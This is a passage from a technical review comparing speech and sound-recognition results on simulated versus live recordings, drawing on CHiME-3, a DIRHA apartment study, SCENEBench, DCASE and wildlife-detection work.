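Critics had complained that a talker fixed to one spot was too artificial. For CHiME-2, the organisers measured impulse responses at 121 points on a small grid and used them to simulate a talker who moved by up to 5 cm during a command. Teams that tried both the fixed and moving talkers got equal scores.

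Other doubts were harder to settle: the studio readers had not heard any noise, the SNRs might not be typical of real use, and a few measured responses could not represent the variety of real rooms and microphones. According to Barker and colleagues, nobody had directly compared real and simulated test sets before CHiME-3. The earlier REVERB challenge had included both, but with talkers at different distances, so Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues considered the comparison unfair in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (2017).

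### How CHiME-3 paired live and simulated speech

Twelve American talkers read newspaper sentences from a tablet on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and beside a street junction. The frame around the tablet held six microphones, one facing backwards, and was about 40 cm from the talker's mouth. The talkers also wore a headset microphone. They first read about 100 sentences in a soundproof booth, and they repeated any sentence they misread. After every ten sentences, the tablet prompted them to change position.

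Four of the talkers provided training data, four provided a development set of 1,640 recordings for tuning systems, and four provided a final test set of 1,320. The organisers made a simulated twin for every development and test recording in five steps:

1. They estimated how the headset signal had changed on its way to each tablet microphone, in short blocks of time and separately for each frequency. Applying these changes to the headset signal gave an estimate of the speech in the tablet recording.
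2. They subtracted this speech from the tablet recording. What remained was their estimate of the noise, and comparing the two gave the SNR.
3. They tracked the talker's position from small differences in the time at which the voice reached each microphone.
4. They took a booth recording of the same sentence and delayed it by a slightly different amount for each microphone, to match the position of the live talker from moment to moment.
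5. They added the estimated noise at the SNR of the live recording.

The twin therefore has the right words, noise, movement and average SNR, but its speech travels to each microphone only in a straight line. Vincent and colleagues list what the simulation left out, including early reflections (the first echoes, from nearby surfaces such as a table or window), later reverberation, differences between the microphones, and microphone faults. The organisers omitted these because they could not estimate them reliably from noisy recordings.

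### Did simulation predict the size of the error?

On the development set, the older of the two baseline recognisers had a word error rate (WER) of 18.70% on live speech and 18.71% on simulated speech. On the test set, its WER was 33.23% on live speech and 21.59% on simulated speech. A developer who trusted the simulation because it matched live speech for the four development talkers would have underestimated the WER for the four test talkers by more than a third.

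Even the agreement on the development set is less impressive when broken down by place. Barker and colleagues give these WERs for the other baseline, a neural network:

| Place | Development, live | Development, simulated | Test, live | Test, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 23.5% | 14.6% | 51.8% | 20.6% |
| Café | 13.8% | 17.5% | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| Pedestrian area | 11.4% | 11.2% | 27.2% | 21.7% |
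| Street | 15.8% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 19.9% |

The simulation made the bus too easy in both sets and the café too hard in the development set, so the errors partly cancelled in the development average. The bus alone accounts for about two thirds of the gap in the test set. In both sets, the bus was the hardest place for live speech and the café was the hardest in simulation, so a team that relied on the simulation would have focused on the wrong place.

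Vincent and colleagues attribute most of the gap between live and simulated speech in the test set to the talkers, who spoke less intelligibly in the noisy places than in the booth. The development talkers were about equally intelligible in both. The headset recordings give some support for this explanation, because the test talkers caused more errors than the development talkers there too, even though the microphone was close to their mouths. Barker and colleagues give other reasons why the test set was harder than the development set, including a fast talker, lower SNRs and more microphone faults. The first two can't easily explain this gap, because the fast talker was also fast in the booth and each simulated twin used the SNR estimated for its live recording.

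The talkers probably don't explain the whole gap. CHiME-4 reused the same recordings with different combinations of microphones. With a single microphone, chosen separately for each sentence, the older type of recogniser had a WER of 37.5% on live test speech and 33.3% on simulated speech, a gap of 4 points instead of 12. With several microphones and a better language model, the neural network had a WER of 11.5% on live speech and 10.9% on simulated speech. In one team's CHiME-3 results, the simulated test sentences were harder than the live ones (23.9% against 20.2%). If less intelligible speech were the only cause, the gap should not have changed direction.

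The CHiME-3 baseline used only microphone 5, which may have contributed to the gap. The simulated speech had the same level on every microphone, but the noise came from real recordings, so its level varied with each microphone's sensitivity. Microphone 5 was one of the less sensitive, so its simulated data probably had quieter noise but equally loud speech. This would have made the simulation too easy, and the close match on the development set would have been partly a coincidence.

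### What people do when they talk in noise

Live recordings include the Lombard effect, which shows in the sound levels of CHiME-3. Barker and colleagues found that the bus was much quieter than the other three places. If talkers had spoken equally loudly everywhere, the bus recordings would have had the highest SNR, but they did not. Talkers probably raised their voices in loud places, particularly beside the street, and spoke quietly on the bus so that other passengers would not overhear them.

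Mixing speech recorded in a booth with street noise at their original levels would give the wrong SNR, because people speak at a different volume in a booth than in noise. Copying the SNR from a live recording, as CHiME-3 did, corrects the loudness but not the articulation, which also differs between someone murmuring on a bus and someone reading in a booth.

Another possible explanation, according to Barker and colleagues, is that the headset microphone picked up some background noise, which the method counted as speech. This would inflate the estimated SNR most in the loudest places and make the four places look more alike than they were. The organisers used the same estimates to mix the twins, so an inflated estimate would leave a twin with too little noise. This could be another reason why some of the simulated speech was too easy.

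In CHiME-3, the test talkers' live speech was less intelligible than their booth speech, while the development talkers showed little difference. This is unexpected, because leaving out the Lombard effect should make a test too hard. Each set had only four talkers, so the results may reflect individual habits. The talkers were also holding a tablet, sometimes on a shaking bus, so the experiment does not isolate the Lombard effect. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a designer could correct for the missing effect by subtracting a fixed number of points.

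A better-controlled experiment would have the same people read in a quiet room with and without noise in their headphones. Researchers could then add identical noise to both sets of recordings at the same SNR and compare the errors. The microphone and room would also stay the same, so only the manner of speaking would differ.

### Did simulation rank the systems correctly?

The published CHiME-3 results list WERs on both test sets for 25 submitted systems. The system from Yoshioka and colleagues came first on both, with 5.8% on live speech and 4.5% on simulated speech. The rank correlation between the two test sets is 0.62 across all 25 systems, so the simulated results were a moderate guide to the ranking on live speech. Among the 16 systems with a WER below 15% on live speech, the correlation is only 0.21.

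Some systems performed very differently on simulated and live speech. The system from Baby and colleagues came sixth on simulated speech, with a WER of 6.9%, but 22nd on live speech, with 23.1%. The system from Hori and colleagues came second on live speech but tied for twelfth on simulated speech. Barker and colleagues found no significant correlation between simulated and live results among systems with simulated WERs between 6% and 10%. They later recommended "extreme caution" in interpreting challenges that use only simulated speech.

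The comparison may be somewhat unfair to simulation, because the organisers had announced they would rank systems on live speech. This gave teams a reason to choose methods that worked on live recordings, even if those methods did little for simulated ones. Barker and colleagues note that the results might have been different if teams had tuned their systems for simulated speech.

### A fix that worked only in simulation

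With several microphones, a program can favour sound from one direction, a technique called beamforming. The simplest kind, delay-and-sum, shifts the signals so that the talker's voice lines up in all of them and then averages them. This preserves the voice and partly cancels noise from other directions. If the noise at five microphones were independent, the SNR would rise by 10 log₁₀ 5, or 7 dB. The benefit is usually smaller because nearby microphones pick up similar noise.

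Minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming is more ambitious. It measures how the noise at each microphone relates to the noise at the others, and then finds the combination of signals that leaves the least noise without changing sound from the talker's direction. In symbols, it chooses the weights **w** that solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \mathbf{w}^H \mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}^H \mathbf{d} = 1$$

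Here **R** describes the noise at the microphones, **d** describes how speech from the talker's direction should reach them, and *H* marks a transposed vector with complex values conjugated. The CHiME-3 baseline included a beamformer of this kind. Vincent and colleagues give one team's development-set results for it and for several alternatives, all with the older type of recogniser:

| Processing | Live WER | Simulated WER |
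|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70% | 18.71% |
| MVDR | 18.20% | 10.78% |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.43% | 14.52% |
| Delay-and-sum with Zelinski's filter | 14.29% | 15.25% |
| Delay-and-sum with Simmer's filter | 12.75% | 14.14% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.72% | 12.50% |

MVDR was the best of the five methods in simulation, where it removed 42% of the errors, but the worst on live speech, where it removed 3%. The other four ranked in nearly the same order on both, and each helped more on live speech than in simulation. Delay-and-sum, for instance, lowered the WER by 6.3 points on live speech and 4.2 in simulation.

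MVDR failed because of the missing reflections. A small example with two microphones and one frequency shows how. Suppose the beamformer expects the voice to be equally strong at both microphones, and it measures noise that is half as strong at the second microphone as at the first. Ignoring differences in timing, it can keep the voice and cancel the noise completely with these weights:

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 = -1,\;\; w_2 = 2$$

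In the simulated recordings, the voice arrives as expected and passes through at full strength. In a real café, an echo from the table might partly cancel the voice at the second microphone, leaving it at 0.7 of its expected strength. The output would then be −1 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.4, a loss of 8 dB in the voice at this frequency. Averaging the two microphones would give 0.85, a loss of 1.4 dB. The MVDR weights also multiply the power of any new noise that is independent at the two microphones by (−1)² + 2² = 5, whereas averaging would halve it. The CHiME-3 beamformer had a safeguard against such extreme weights, but it was evidently not enough.

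The echo changes the voice differently at other frequencies, so the damage varies with frequency. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a change in the talker's apparent direction at each frequency, which makes the beamformer cancel some of the speech it should preserve. The simulated speech had no echoes, so it fully satisfied the beamformer's main assumption.

The gap between simulated and live speech widened when Barker and colleagues retrained the older recogniser on speech that their beamformer had processed, most of it simulated. On the test set, WER fell from 21.6% to 10.6% on simulated speech but rose from 33.2% to 37.4% on live speech. They suspect that the beamformer cleaned the simulated training speech so well that it no longer resembled the live test speech.

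With a recogniser trained only on clean speech, the same beamformer lowered the WER on live development speech from 55.7% to 41.9%, but it barely helped on the test set. The beamformer therefore removed some harmful noise from live recordings, but it gave no benefit with a recogniser that was already robust to noise. Single-microphone denoising similarly failed to help the models in RSA-Bench.

### Fixes that worked on both

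The problem was the assumption about direction, not MVDR itself. The winning team, Yoshioka and colleagues, also used an MVDR beamformer, but theirs estimated from the recording how the voice reached each microphone, including any weakening caused by echoes. Their beamformer performed similarly on live and simulated speech.

Vincent and colleagues conclude that most techniques, apart from direction-based MVDR, brought similar relative improvements on live and simulated speech. For example, one beamformer used a neural network, trained only on simulated speech, to separate speech from noise. It lowered the test-set WER from 33.2% to 16.5% on live speech and from 21.6% to 11.2% on simulated speech. The simulated WERs were much too low as estimates of the live ones, but the share of errors removed was almost the same, at 50% live and 48% simulated. In another experiment, five neural-network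 designs ranked in the same order on live and simulated speech, in both the development and test sets.

There were exceptions in both directions. Programs that remove reverberation helped on live speech but helped less, or even did harm, on simulated speech, which had no reverberation to remove. A developer who tested only on the simulated set might have rejected a useful method. One team's extra neural-network features improved recognition of simulated speech but not live speech, and Vincent and colleagues could not explain why.

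This conclusion sounds more favourable to simulation than the warning about extreme caution, although the four researchers who gave that warning also helped to write this analysis. The two concern different questions. Simulation can be a good guide to whether one change helps a particular recogniser but a poor guide to how 25 complete systems rank, because a single component that exploits the missing echoes is enough to move a system many places. Baby and colleagues' system has a large gap between its simulated and live WERs, as does the neural baseline with its MVDR beamformer (11.2% simulated and 33.8% live), which would fit this explanation.

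Vincent and colleagues also tested how much the choice of training noise mattered. Leaving out café noise raised the WER in the café only from 19.4% to 20.9%, compared with training on the same amount of data from all four places. Leaving out bus noise had a larger effect, raising the WER on the bus from 32.8% to 35.5%. For these recognisers, the number of microphones mattered far more than an exact match between training and test noise. Using one microphone instead of five doubled the average WER from 11.3% to 22.8%.

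### An apartment with measured echoes

Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2016), in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, paired live speech with speech simulated using measured echoes. They worked in an apartment from DIRHA, a European project on voice control in the home. Four American talkers first read 272 newspaper sentences in a studio, then read them again in the apartment's living room, standing or sitting still, while microphones on the walls and ceiling recorded them.

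For every position and direction used in the live readings, the researchers put a loudspeaker in the talker's place and measured the room impulse response. They then convolved the studio speech with these responses and added background noise. Ravanelli (2017), in *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition*, explains why they measured with a tone whose pitch rises exponentially. A loud tone makes the measurement less sensitive to background noise, but it makes the loudspeaker distort. When the pitch rises exponentially, the distortion appears before the direct sound in the calculated response, separate from the room's echoes.

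These are the WERs of the simplest of their six recognisers and of the best, a neural network:

| Recogniser and microphones | Live | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest, one ceiling microphone | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| Simplest, delay-and-sum | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Neural network, one ceiling microphone | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Neural network, delay-and-sum | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Neural network, best microphone for each sentence | 7.2% | 7.6% |

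The simulated WER was within 2.5 points of the live WER for all six recognisers and all three ways of using the microphones. For each way of using the microphones, the recognisers ranked in the same order on live and simulated speech. Delay-and-sum lowered the neural network's WER by 1.3 points on live speech and 1.6 points on simulated speech. The simulation therefore predicted the WER, the ranking and the benefit of delay-and-sum fairly well, at least for four talkers in one room.

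Ravanelli and colleagues also replaced the measured responses with calculated ones. Their method treats each echo as sound from a mirror image of the talker behind a wall. It models the room as an empty box, leaving out the furniture and irregular surfaces of a real living room. The neural network's WER rose to 15.3%, widening its gap from the live result from 1.2 to 3.3 points. Using a calculated response instead of a measured one to prepare the training speech had a larger effect, raising the WER on live speech from 12.0% to 16.3%.

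### Why the apartment simulation was closer

Measured echoes are one reason for the better match, but the apartment was also much easier to simulate. Its main difficulty was reverberation, not noise, so the talkers had little reason to raise their voices. They kept still, no strangers sat next to them, and the microphones were fixed to the building. In CHiME-3, the talkers moved around with a tablet whose connections sometimes failed, and the organisers had to extract the noise from recordings that also contained speech.

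Of this evidence, only the comparison with calculated echoes changes the echoes and nothing else. In the apartment, using measured echoes instead of calculated ones brought the neural network's simulated WER about 2 points closer to the live WER. The gap in the CHiME-3 test set was 12 points, so measured echoes alone might not have closed it. They could still have mattered a great deal for MVDR. Ravanelli and colleagues tested only delay-and-sum, which had also worked in CHiME-3, so their results do not show whether MVDR would behave realistically with measured echoes.

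Measuring the echoes is also harder outside a laboratory. A researcher can play loud sweeps in an empty apartment, but not easily on a bus full of passengers, and the echoes change whenever someone moves the tablet.

### Evidence from current recognisers

Computer models of rooms have improved since the apartment study. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) compared measured and calculated room responses using current recognisers. The researchers recorded 15 talkers in a room without echoes and combined the speech with both kinds of response for a real office. Their software simulates sound as waves up to 2 kHz and as rays above that, and it models the wall treatments and furniture. The office had three versions: with bare brick walls, with furniture, and with sound-absorbing panels.

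For the 15 leading recognisers, the average WER was 29.0% with measured responses and 27.7% with calculated ones. The difference for any one recogniser was at most 2.8 points, while WERs ranged from 20% to 45% across recognisers. Calculated responses should therefore separate good systems from poor ones in this office, though two systems with similar scores could easily swap ranks. Most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, an acoustic simulation company, so an independent replication would be useful.

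This is a narrower test than CHiME-3. Both versions use the same recordings of sentences read in quiet, so the comparison leaves out the Lombard effect and all other ways talkers respond to noise. It supports replacing measured echoes with calculated ones, but not replacing live speech in a noisy place with simulated speech.

Movement seems to matter less than echoes or noise. When Saini and colleagues simulated a talker walking through a room, the average WER rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points, whereas it rose by 31 points from a low-noise room to a high-noise one. Scores in CHiME-2 were likewise equal for moving and fixed talkers. Barker and colleagues also found no strong evidence that movement affected recognition in the live recordings of CHiME-3, although the talkers mostly stayed fairly still while reading.

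Simulation remains a risky way to judge fixes that depend on the exact layout of the microphones. *RealMAN* (2024), a collection of live recordings from microphone arrays, includes an experiment with a method for handling microphones that are not quite where the software expects them. The method was very effective on simulated speech but helped only slightly on live recordings. The researchers concluded that the simulation still differed from reality in ways they had not identified, so modelling the known echoes more accurately may not be enough to make such a test reliable.

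## Natural recordings as a check on tests of sound recognition

In tests of sound recognition, the targets are sounds that a speech recogniser should ignore, such as a siren that an app has to report to alert deaf users to danger. Speech may mask these sounds. Designers still mix the clips for many of these tests by computer, partly because they then know exactly which sounds each clip contains and when each one starts and stops. With a real recording, someone has to listen and write this down.

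A paired test like CHiME-3 is rarely possible here, because a sound such as a dog's bark can't be repeated exactly in a kitchen and a studio. Researchers can instead use matched-sample validation, in which they build a large synthetic test and collect a smaller set of natural recordings with similar sounds. They then ask the same models the same questions about both sets and compare the scores, rankings and mistakes. Because the individual clips don't correspond, a gap in the results could come from the mixing or from any other difference between the sets, such as which sounds they contain and how loud those sounds are.

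### Background sounds under speech

Iyer and colleagues validated SCENEBench with 20 natural clips for each of three tasks. They tested GPT-4o, a Gemini model, Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2, all from 2025 or earlier and well behind current models.

In the main task, 2,000 ESC-50 clips played under lines of everyday dialogue, once with a higher voice and once with a lower one. Each model first described everything it could hear. If it left out the background sound, it received a second question about that sound. Finally, the model chose the sound from four options. The natural clips were five-second excerpts in which people spoke while something else made a noise. They came from AudioSet, a large labelled collection of YouTube audio.

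| Model | Unprompted, synthetic | Unprompted, natural | Four options, synthetic | Four options, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.3% | 50% | 60.2% | 90% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.6% | 70% | 74.2% | 80% |
| Gemini | 8.6% | 45% | 30.8% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 60% | 8.0% | 70% |
| DeSTA2 | 2.9% | 0% | 24.9% | 40% |
| Average | 13.6% | 45.0% | 39.6% | 72.0% |

The synthetic clips were much harder. Iyer and colleagues explain that in many of the natural clips the background sound did not overlap the whole recording, so the models could hear it separately from the speech, whereas the synthetic clips mixed the two fully. This resembles the glimpsing account of hearing, in which listeners follow speech through gaps in the noise, except that here the model needs gaps in the speech to hear the background. The explanation is also consistent with the models' mistakes. In 75% of the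 wrong descriptions they classified, the model reported the speech and never mentioned the background.

The choice of clips may also explain part of the gap. Iyer and colleagues picked AudioSet clips with clearly annotated sounds and centred each excerpt on the sound. Annotators can label only what they hear, so the natural set probably has few faint sounds, whereas synthetic mixtures can include sounds that are inaudible under the speech.

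The levels of the synthetic sounds are also uncertain, because the paper describes overlaying the clips at their original volumes in one place and mixing them at equal levels in another. Level can greatly change scores. In *Noise-Robust Sound Event Detection and Counting via Language-Queried Sound Separation* (2025), the score of a household sound detector fell from 0.306 to 0.088 as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) went from 10 to −5 dB. *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?* mixes speech with recordings of homes, streets and stations at several SNRs. Researchers could use a similar design to compare natural and synthetic clips at similar levels.

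GPT-4o scored 8.0% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, so poor hearing alone can't easily explain the score. Iyer and colleagues marked "unsure" as wrong, so the model may have scored below chance by often declining to choose. If so, some of its improvement on natural clips could come from answering more often.

### Volume curves in place of movement

SCENEBench also tests whether models can detect that a sound source is moving. Iyer and colleagues simulated movement by changing the volume of ESC-50 clips. For an approaching source, the amplitude rises linearly from 10% to 100%, and for a receding one it falls back. For a source moving back and forth past the listener, it rises and falls four times.

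Real movement follows a different curve. In open air, amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so a tenfold rise corresponds to a source that comes from 10 metres away to 1 metre. At constant speed, it would be 5.5 metres away at the halfway point:

$$\text{real amplitude} = \frac{1}{5.5} = 18\%, \qquad \text{amplitude on the straight line} = \frac{10\% + 100\%}{2} = 55\%$$

A real source therefore stays quiet for longer and then gets loud quickly. Its pitch also changes. An ambulance at 50 km/h sounds about 4% higher than its true pitch as it approaches and 4% lower as it drives away. For future work, Iyer and colleagues propose adding recordings of moving vehicles, which would include this Doppler effect.

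On the synthetic clips, the models described the right movement 9.8% of the time without prompting and 36.2% of the time when asked directly, compared with 3% and 15% on the natural clips. Iyer and colleagues suggest that scores fell on the natural clips because real changes in loudness are subtler than the volume curves used in the synthetic ones, and because many natural clips contained speech, which the models transcribed instead of describing the movement.

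But the natural clips may contain little movement. Iyer and colleagues took them from ESC-50 and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, selecting passages in which the sound grew louder, grew quieter or fluctuated. An audiobook reader who gets louder is probably raising their voice rather than moving towards the microphone. A model that correctly reported no movement would get no credit. The drop to 3% is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic test overestimates how well models detect real movement. A better check would use recordings of vehicles whose paths the researchers had measured.

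The third comparison used speech that mixes languages. For the synthetic version, Iyer and colleagues machine-translated part of an English sentence and had a speech synthesiser read the result. GPT-4o's transcripts of mixed Mandarin and English were 84.7% similar to the correct text for the synthetic speech and 57.5% for recordings of bilingual speakers. The bilingual speakers often used only a few English words in a longer passage of another language, and the models tended to miss those words.

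### Does the order of the models hold?

Iyer and colleagues borrow a check from research on image recognition and conclude that the models rank in largely the same order on natural clips as on synthetic ones, although the order within each task differs. The scores give only limited support for this. The rank correlation between synthetic and natural clips is 0.5 for unprompted mentions of background sounds, 0.72 for the four-option question, and 0.53 for the direct question about movement. With five models, a random shuffle produces a correlation of at least 0.5 more than a fifth of the time.

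Much of the agreement comes from DeSTA2, which was the weakest model at describing background sounds in both sets. Without it, the correlation for unprompted mentions is zero. Among the other four models, Qwen2-Audio ranked first on synthetic clips but third on natural ones, while GPT-4o ranked last on synthetic clips but second on natural ones. A developer could have used the synthetic test to rule out DeSTA2, but not to choose among the others.

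### How much 20 clips can establish

The natural order is itself uncertain, because 20 clips give only a rough estimate of each score. Gemini mentioned the background in 9 of its 20 natural clips. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of clips and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.546 \pm 0.238}{1.192} = 26\% \text{ to } 66\%$$

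Gemini's synthetic score of 8.6% is far below the interval, so these natural clips were easier for it. The same is true of GPT-4o and Audio Flamingo 3. However, the interval accounts only for chance in which clips the researchers drew, so it can't correct for any preference for clearly audible sounds.

Twenty clips are far too few to rank similar models. Audio Flamingo 3 mentioned the background in 14 and GPT-4o in 12. Suppose they disagreed on six clips, with only Audio Flamingo 3 mentioning the background in four and only GPT-4o in the other two. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and there would be a 34% chance that at least four of the six favored Audio Flamingo 3.

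The result for movement is also less certain than it looks from the averages. The 3% is 3 correct answers out of 100, but the 100 answers come from five models tested on the same 20 clips, so one unusual clip could affect several answers. The direct question gives firmer evidence of a drop on these clips, at least for Qwen2-Audio, which fell from 57% to 15% (interval 5% to 36%).

Making the synthetic test larger wouldn't help. Its 4,000 clips already give a margin of at most about 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the natural set. The approximate number of natural clips needed for a margin of *m* is

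$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a score near 45%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 95 clips, and a margin of 5 points requires about 380. The clips should come from separate recordings, because ten excerpts from one kitchen provide less information than one excerpt from each of ten kitchens.

### Household sounds in the DCASE challenges

The yearly Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events (DCASE) competition provides larger comparisons for household sounds. Its early rounds in 2013 and 2016 included tests on synthetic office scenes. These scenes let the organisers control the noise and the density of sounds, and gave them a very accurate answer key, according to *Sound Event Detection in Synthetic Audio* (Lafay, Benetos and Lagrange, 2017).

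Later rounds used DESED, a collection of ten-second household scenes. Some are real recordings from AudioSet, and others are mixtures of separately recorded sounds. Systems had to name each sound and report when it started and stopped. The main measure was the F-score, which is high only when a system finds most of the sounds and raises few false alarms. A detection counted only if its start time was within 0.2 seconds of the correct one and its end time met a similar rule.

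The synthetic scenes could be much too easy. *Improving Sound Event Detection In Domestic Environments Using Sound Separation* (Turpault, Wisdom and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2020 baseline system had an F-score of 62.6 on synthetic scenes, but 37.8 and 39.0 on two sets of real recordings. The paper also tests separating the sounds before detecting them. One way of combining the separated sounds looked better on synthetic scenes, but results on the real recordings did not confirm the improvement.

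In a companion study, Turpault, Serizel and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Event Detection and Separation*, generated scenes that matched real ones in the number of sounds per clip, the mix of sounds and which sounds occurred together. They compared the baseline and the systems of the ten leading teams. The average F-score was 45.6 on the official real recordings and 47.0 on the matched synthetic scenes, but this close agreement hides large differences between systems. Here are six of the eleven:

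| System | Real, 10 seconds | Matched synthetic, 10 seconds | Synthetic, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyazaki | 51.1 | 56.5 | 2.9 |
| Hao | 47.8 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| Ebbers | 47.2 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Liu | 45.2 | 45.3 | 41.7 |
| Huang | 44.7 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Baseline | 36.5 | 46.3 | 3.0 |

Hao's system came second on real scenes but ninth on synthetic ones, and the rank correlation across all eleven systems is 0.56. The similar averages may also be partly a coincidence, because the matched scenes had no echo and no sounds outside the target list. Adding echo lowered the F-score by about 15 points on average, and adding other sounds as loud as the targets lowered it by about 19 points for systems that didn't separate the sounds first. Something else must have made the synthetic scenes harder than real ones, or adding these features would leave them much too hard.

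The last column shows a failure that did not appear in the tests on real recordings. With longer clips, the F-scores of six systems, including the winner, fell to 3.4 or less. These systems missed most of the sounds, although Turpault and colleagues note that the scoring method may have exaggerated the problem for long sounds. The real test clips were only ten seconds long, but a home monitor would run all day.

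Synthetic scenes also make it easy to test for false alarms, because the designer can guarantee that a target is absent. In *A benchmark of state-of-the-art sound event detection systems evaluated on synthetic soundscapes*, Ronchini and Serizel (2022) tested systems from the 2021 challenge on scenes with none of the target sounds. One team's system for precise timing raised 1,098 false alarms, nearly all for short sounds such as barks and clinking dishes. The same team's system for naming sounds correctly raised 500.

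Varying the number of sounds needs more care, because the score can change even if the model recognizes sounds no better. Harish and Abeßer (2025), in *A Three-Level Evaluation Protocol for Acoustic Scene Understanding*, tested two audio language models on synthetic street scenes with two to six sounds. As scenes got busier, Qwen2.5-Omni's F-score fell from 0.35 to 0.23, but Audio Flamingo 2's rose from 0.14 to 0.25. Audio Flamingo 2 found roughly 44% of the sounds throughout and named many that weren't there, so more of its guesses happened to be right in busier scenes. If natural scenes contain fewer sounds than synthetic ones, a model like this could score worse on them for that reason alone.

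### Recent challenges and recordings from homes

The 2025 DCASE challenge on household and office sounds went back to ranking systems entirely on simulated scenes. Systems had to separate the sounds in a scene as well as name them, and scoring the separation requires a clean copy of each sound, which live recordings lack. Yasuda, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set aside 40 real recordings that didn't count towards the ranking. In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 4*, they call for evaluation on real recordings in future.

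The organisers made versions of their simulated scenes in which one element came from the training data. Scores were highest when that element was the room's echoes or the target sounds. Reusing background noise or interfering sounds made little difference. For this task at least, new rooms and new examples of the targets seem to matter more than new background noise.

*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 4* (Nguyen, Yasuda and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation set of 2,567 scenes, including live recordings. Of these scenes, 1,512 counted towards the ranking. The 2026 challenge also added scenes with no targets and scenes with several sources of the same kind, such as two people talking. MERL (2026), Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory, reports that its system labelled sounds in the evaluation set with 76.9% accuracy, against 65.5% for the next best of the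 ten teams. A single figure for the whole set can't show how much accuracy a system loses on live scenes.

*RealDESED* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026) provides a large natural test for detecting household sounds. The team collected 5,710 recordings from 652 people's homes, mostly made on phones. The test set has 1,007 recordings, so a simple percentage score would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 20 points for SCENEBench's natural clips. Their baseline system scored 0.731 out of 1 on average, ranging from 0.44 for light switches to 0.97 for vacuum cleaners. They trained it on recordings from other homes in the same collection, so the score doesn't measure how well a system trained on synthetic scenes would do.

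The correct labels for natural recordings are less certain. When two people marked the same kind of sound in the same recording, the time both marked averaged only 69% of the time either marked. Reviewers checked and corrected the whole test set, and agreement among reviewed recordings was 86%. A system could lose points for marking the end of a footstep at a different time than an annotator did.

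RealDESED's recordings are also more orderly than everyday sound. The participants, who joined through a university course, set out to record scenes with several target sounds and kept those sounds clearly audible. They also left out speech, so the collection can't replace SCENEBench's natural clips as a test of whether a model notices a sound while someone is talking.

### Animal calls in the wild

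Wildlife researchers leave recorders in forests and fields for months and need software to find the few moments when a particular species calls. Soltero, Sigueira and Gutschmidt (2025), in *Robust Bioacoustic Detection via Richly Labelled Synthetic Soundscape Augmentation*, trained a detector for the little owl entirely on synthetic scenes. They cut 30 owl calls out of field recordings and mixed them with natural background noise and sounds such as wind, cars and other species. They tested the detector on 74 real ten-second recordings from New Zealand, about a third of which contained an owl call.

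The detector did well on the real recordings, with an AUC of 0.92, meaning a 92% chance that it scores a random recording with an owl higher than a random one without. It still did clearly worse than on synthetic scenes. Soltero and colleagues suggest that 30 calls didn't cover the variety of real calls and that the mixtures may have differed subtly from field recordings. The true drop could be larger, because they also used the 74 real recordings to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate test scores.

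Increasing the number of synthetic scenes from 100 to 1,000 raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.92, but with 8,000 scenes it fell to 0.89. Soltero and colleagues think the detector may have begun to learn quirks of the mixing process. The drop of 0.03 is weak evidence for this, because with so few real recordings the margin of error on an AUC of 0.92 is about 0.08. If they are right, a synthetic test made by the same process would hide the problem, because the quirks would help the detector there.

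The level of the calls in training also seemed to matter. Soltero and colleagues trained detectors with different minimum SNRs and tested them on a real recording with two very faint calls. Only the detector whose training included calls at −10 dB gave the owl a probability above 50%. The researchers saw similar results in other recordings but didn't measure the effect across the whole test set.

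Training on close-up recordings creates a related problem. Many collections of animal sounds consist of recordings made by pointing a microphone at one animal. Models trained on such recordings often perform worse on field soundscapes, according to Soltero and colleagues, who cite a 2021 study of the bird recogniser BirdNET by Stefan Kahl and colleagues. Distance is one likely reason. A bird 50 metres away is 20 log₁₀(50 ÷ 5) = 20 dB quieter than the same bird at 5 metres, even before leaves and air absorb some of the sound. If the close recording has an SNR of 20 dB, the distant one has 0 dB in the same background noise. Turning a close-up call down by 20 dB would reproduce the change in level, but not the echoes from trees or the loss of high frequencies. Soltero and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking their calls from field recorders.

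Synthetic mixtures can thus be harder or easier than natural recordings, depending on the task. A mixture is likely to be too hard if continuous speech covers a sound that would normally occur in a pause. It is likely to be too easy if the target comes from a clean recording and lacks the distance, echo and variety it would have in a natural one. Both can happen in the same clip, so a designer can't tell from the mixing method alone whether a score is too high or too low.

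## Failures seen in recordings from real use

Long recordings from kitchens and meeting rooms expose failures that short clips rarely trigger, such as attributing words to the wrong speaker or outputting sentences when nobody is talking. An added-noise test usually gives a recogniser one pre-cut sentence from one speaker, while a device in real use picks up hours of sound in which several people talk at once, move around and fall silent.

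### Dinner parties with microphones

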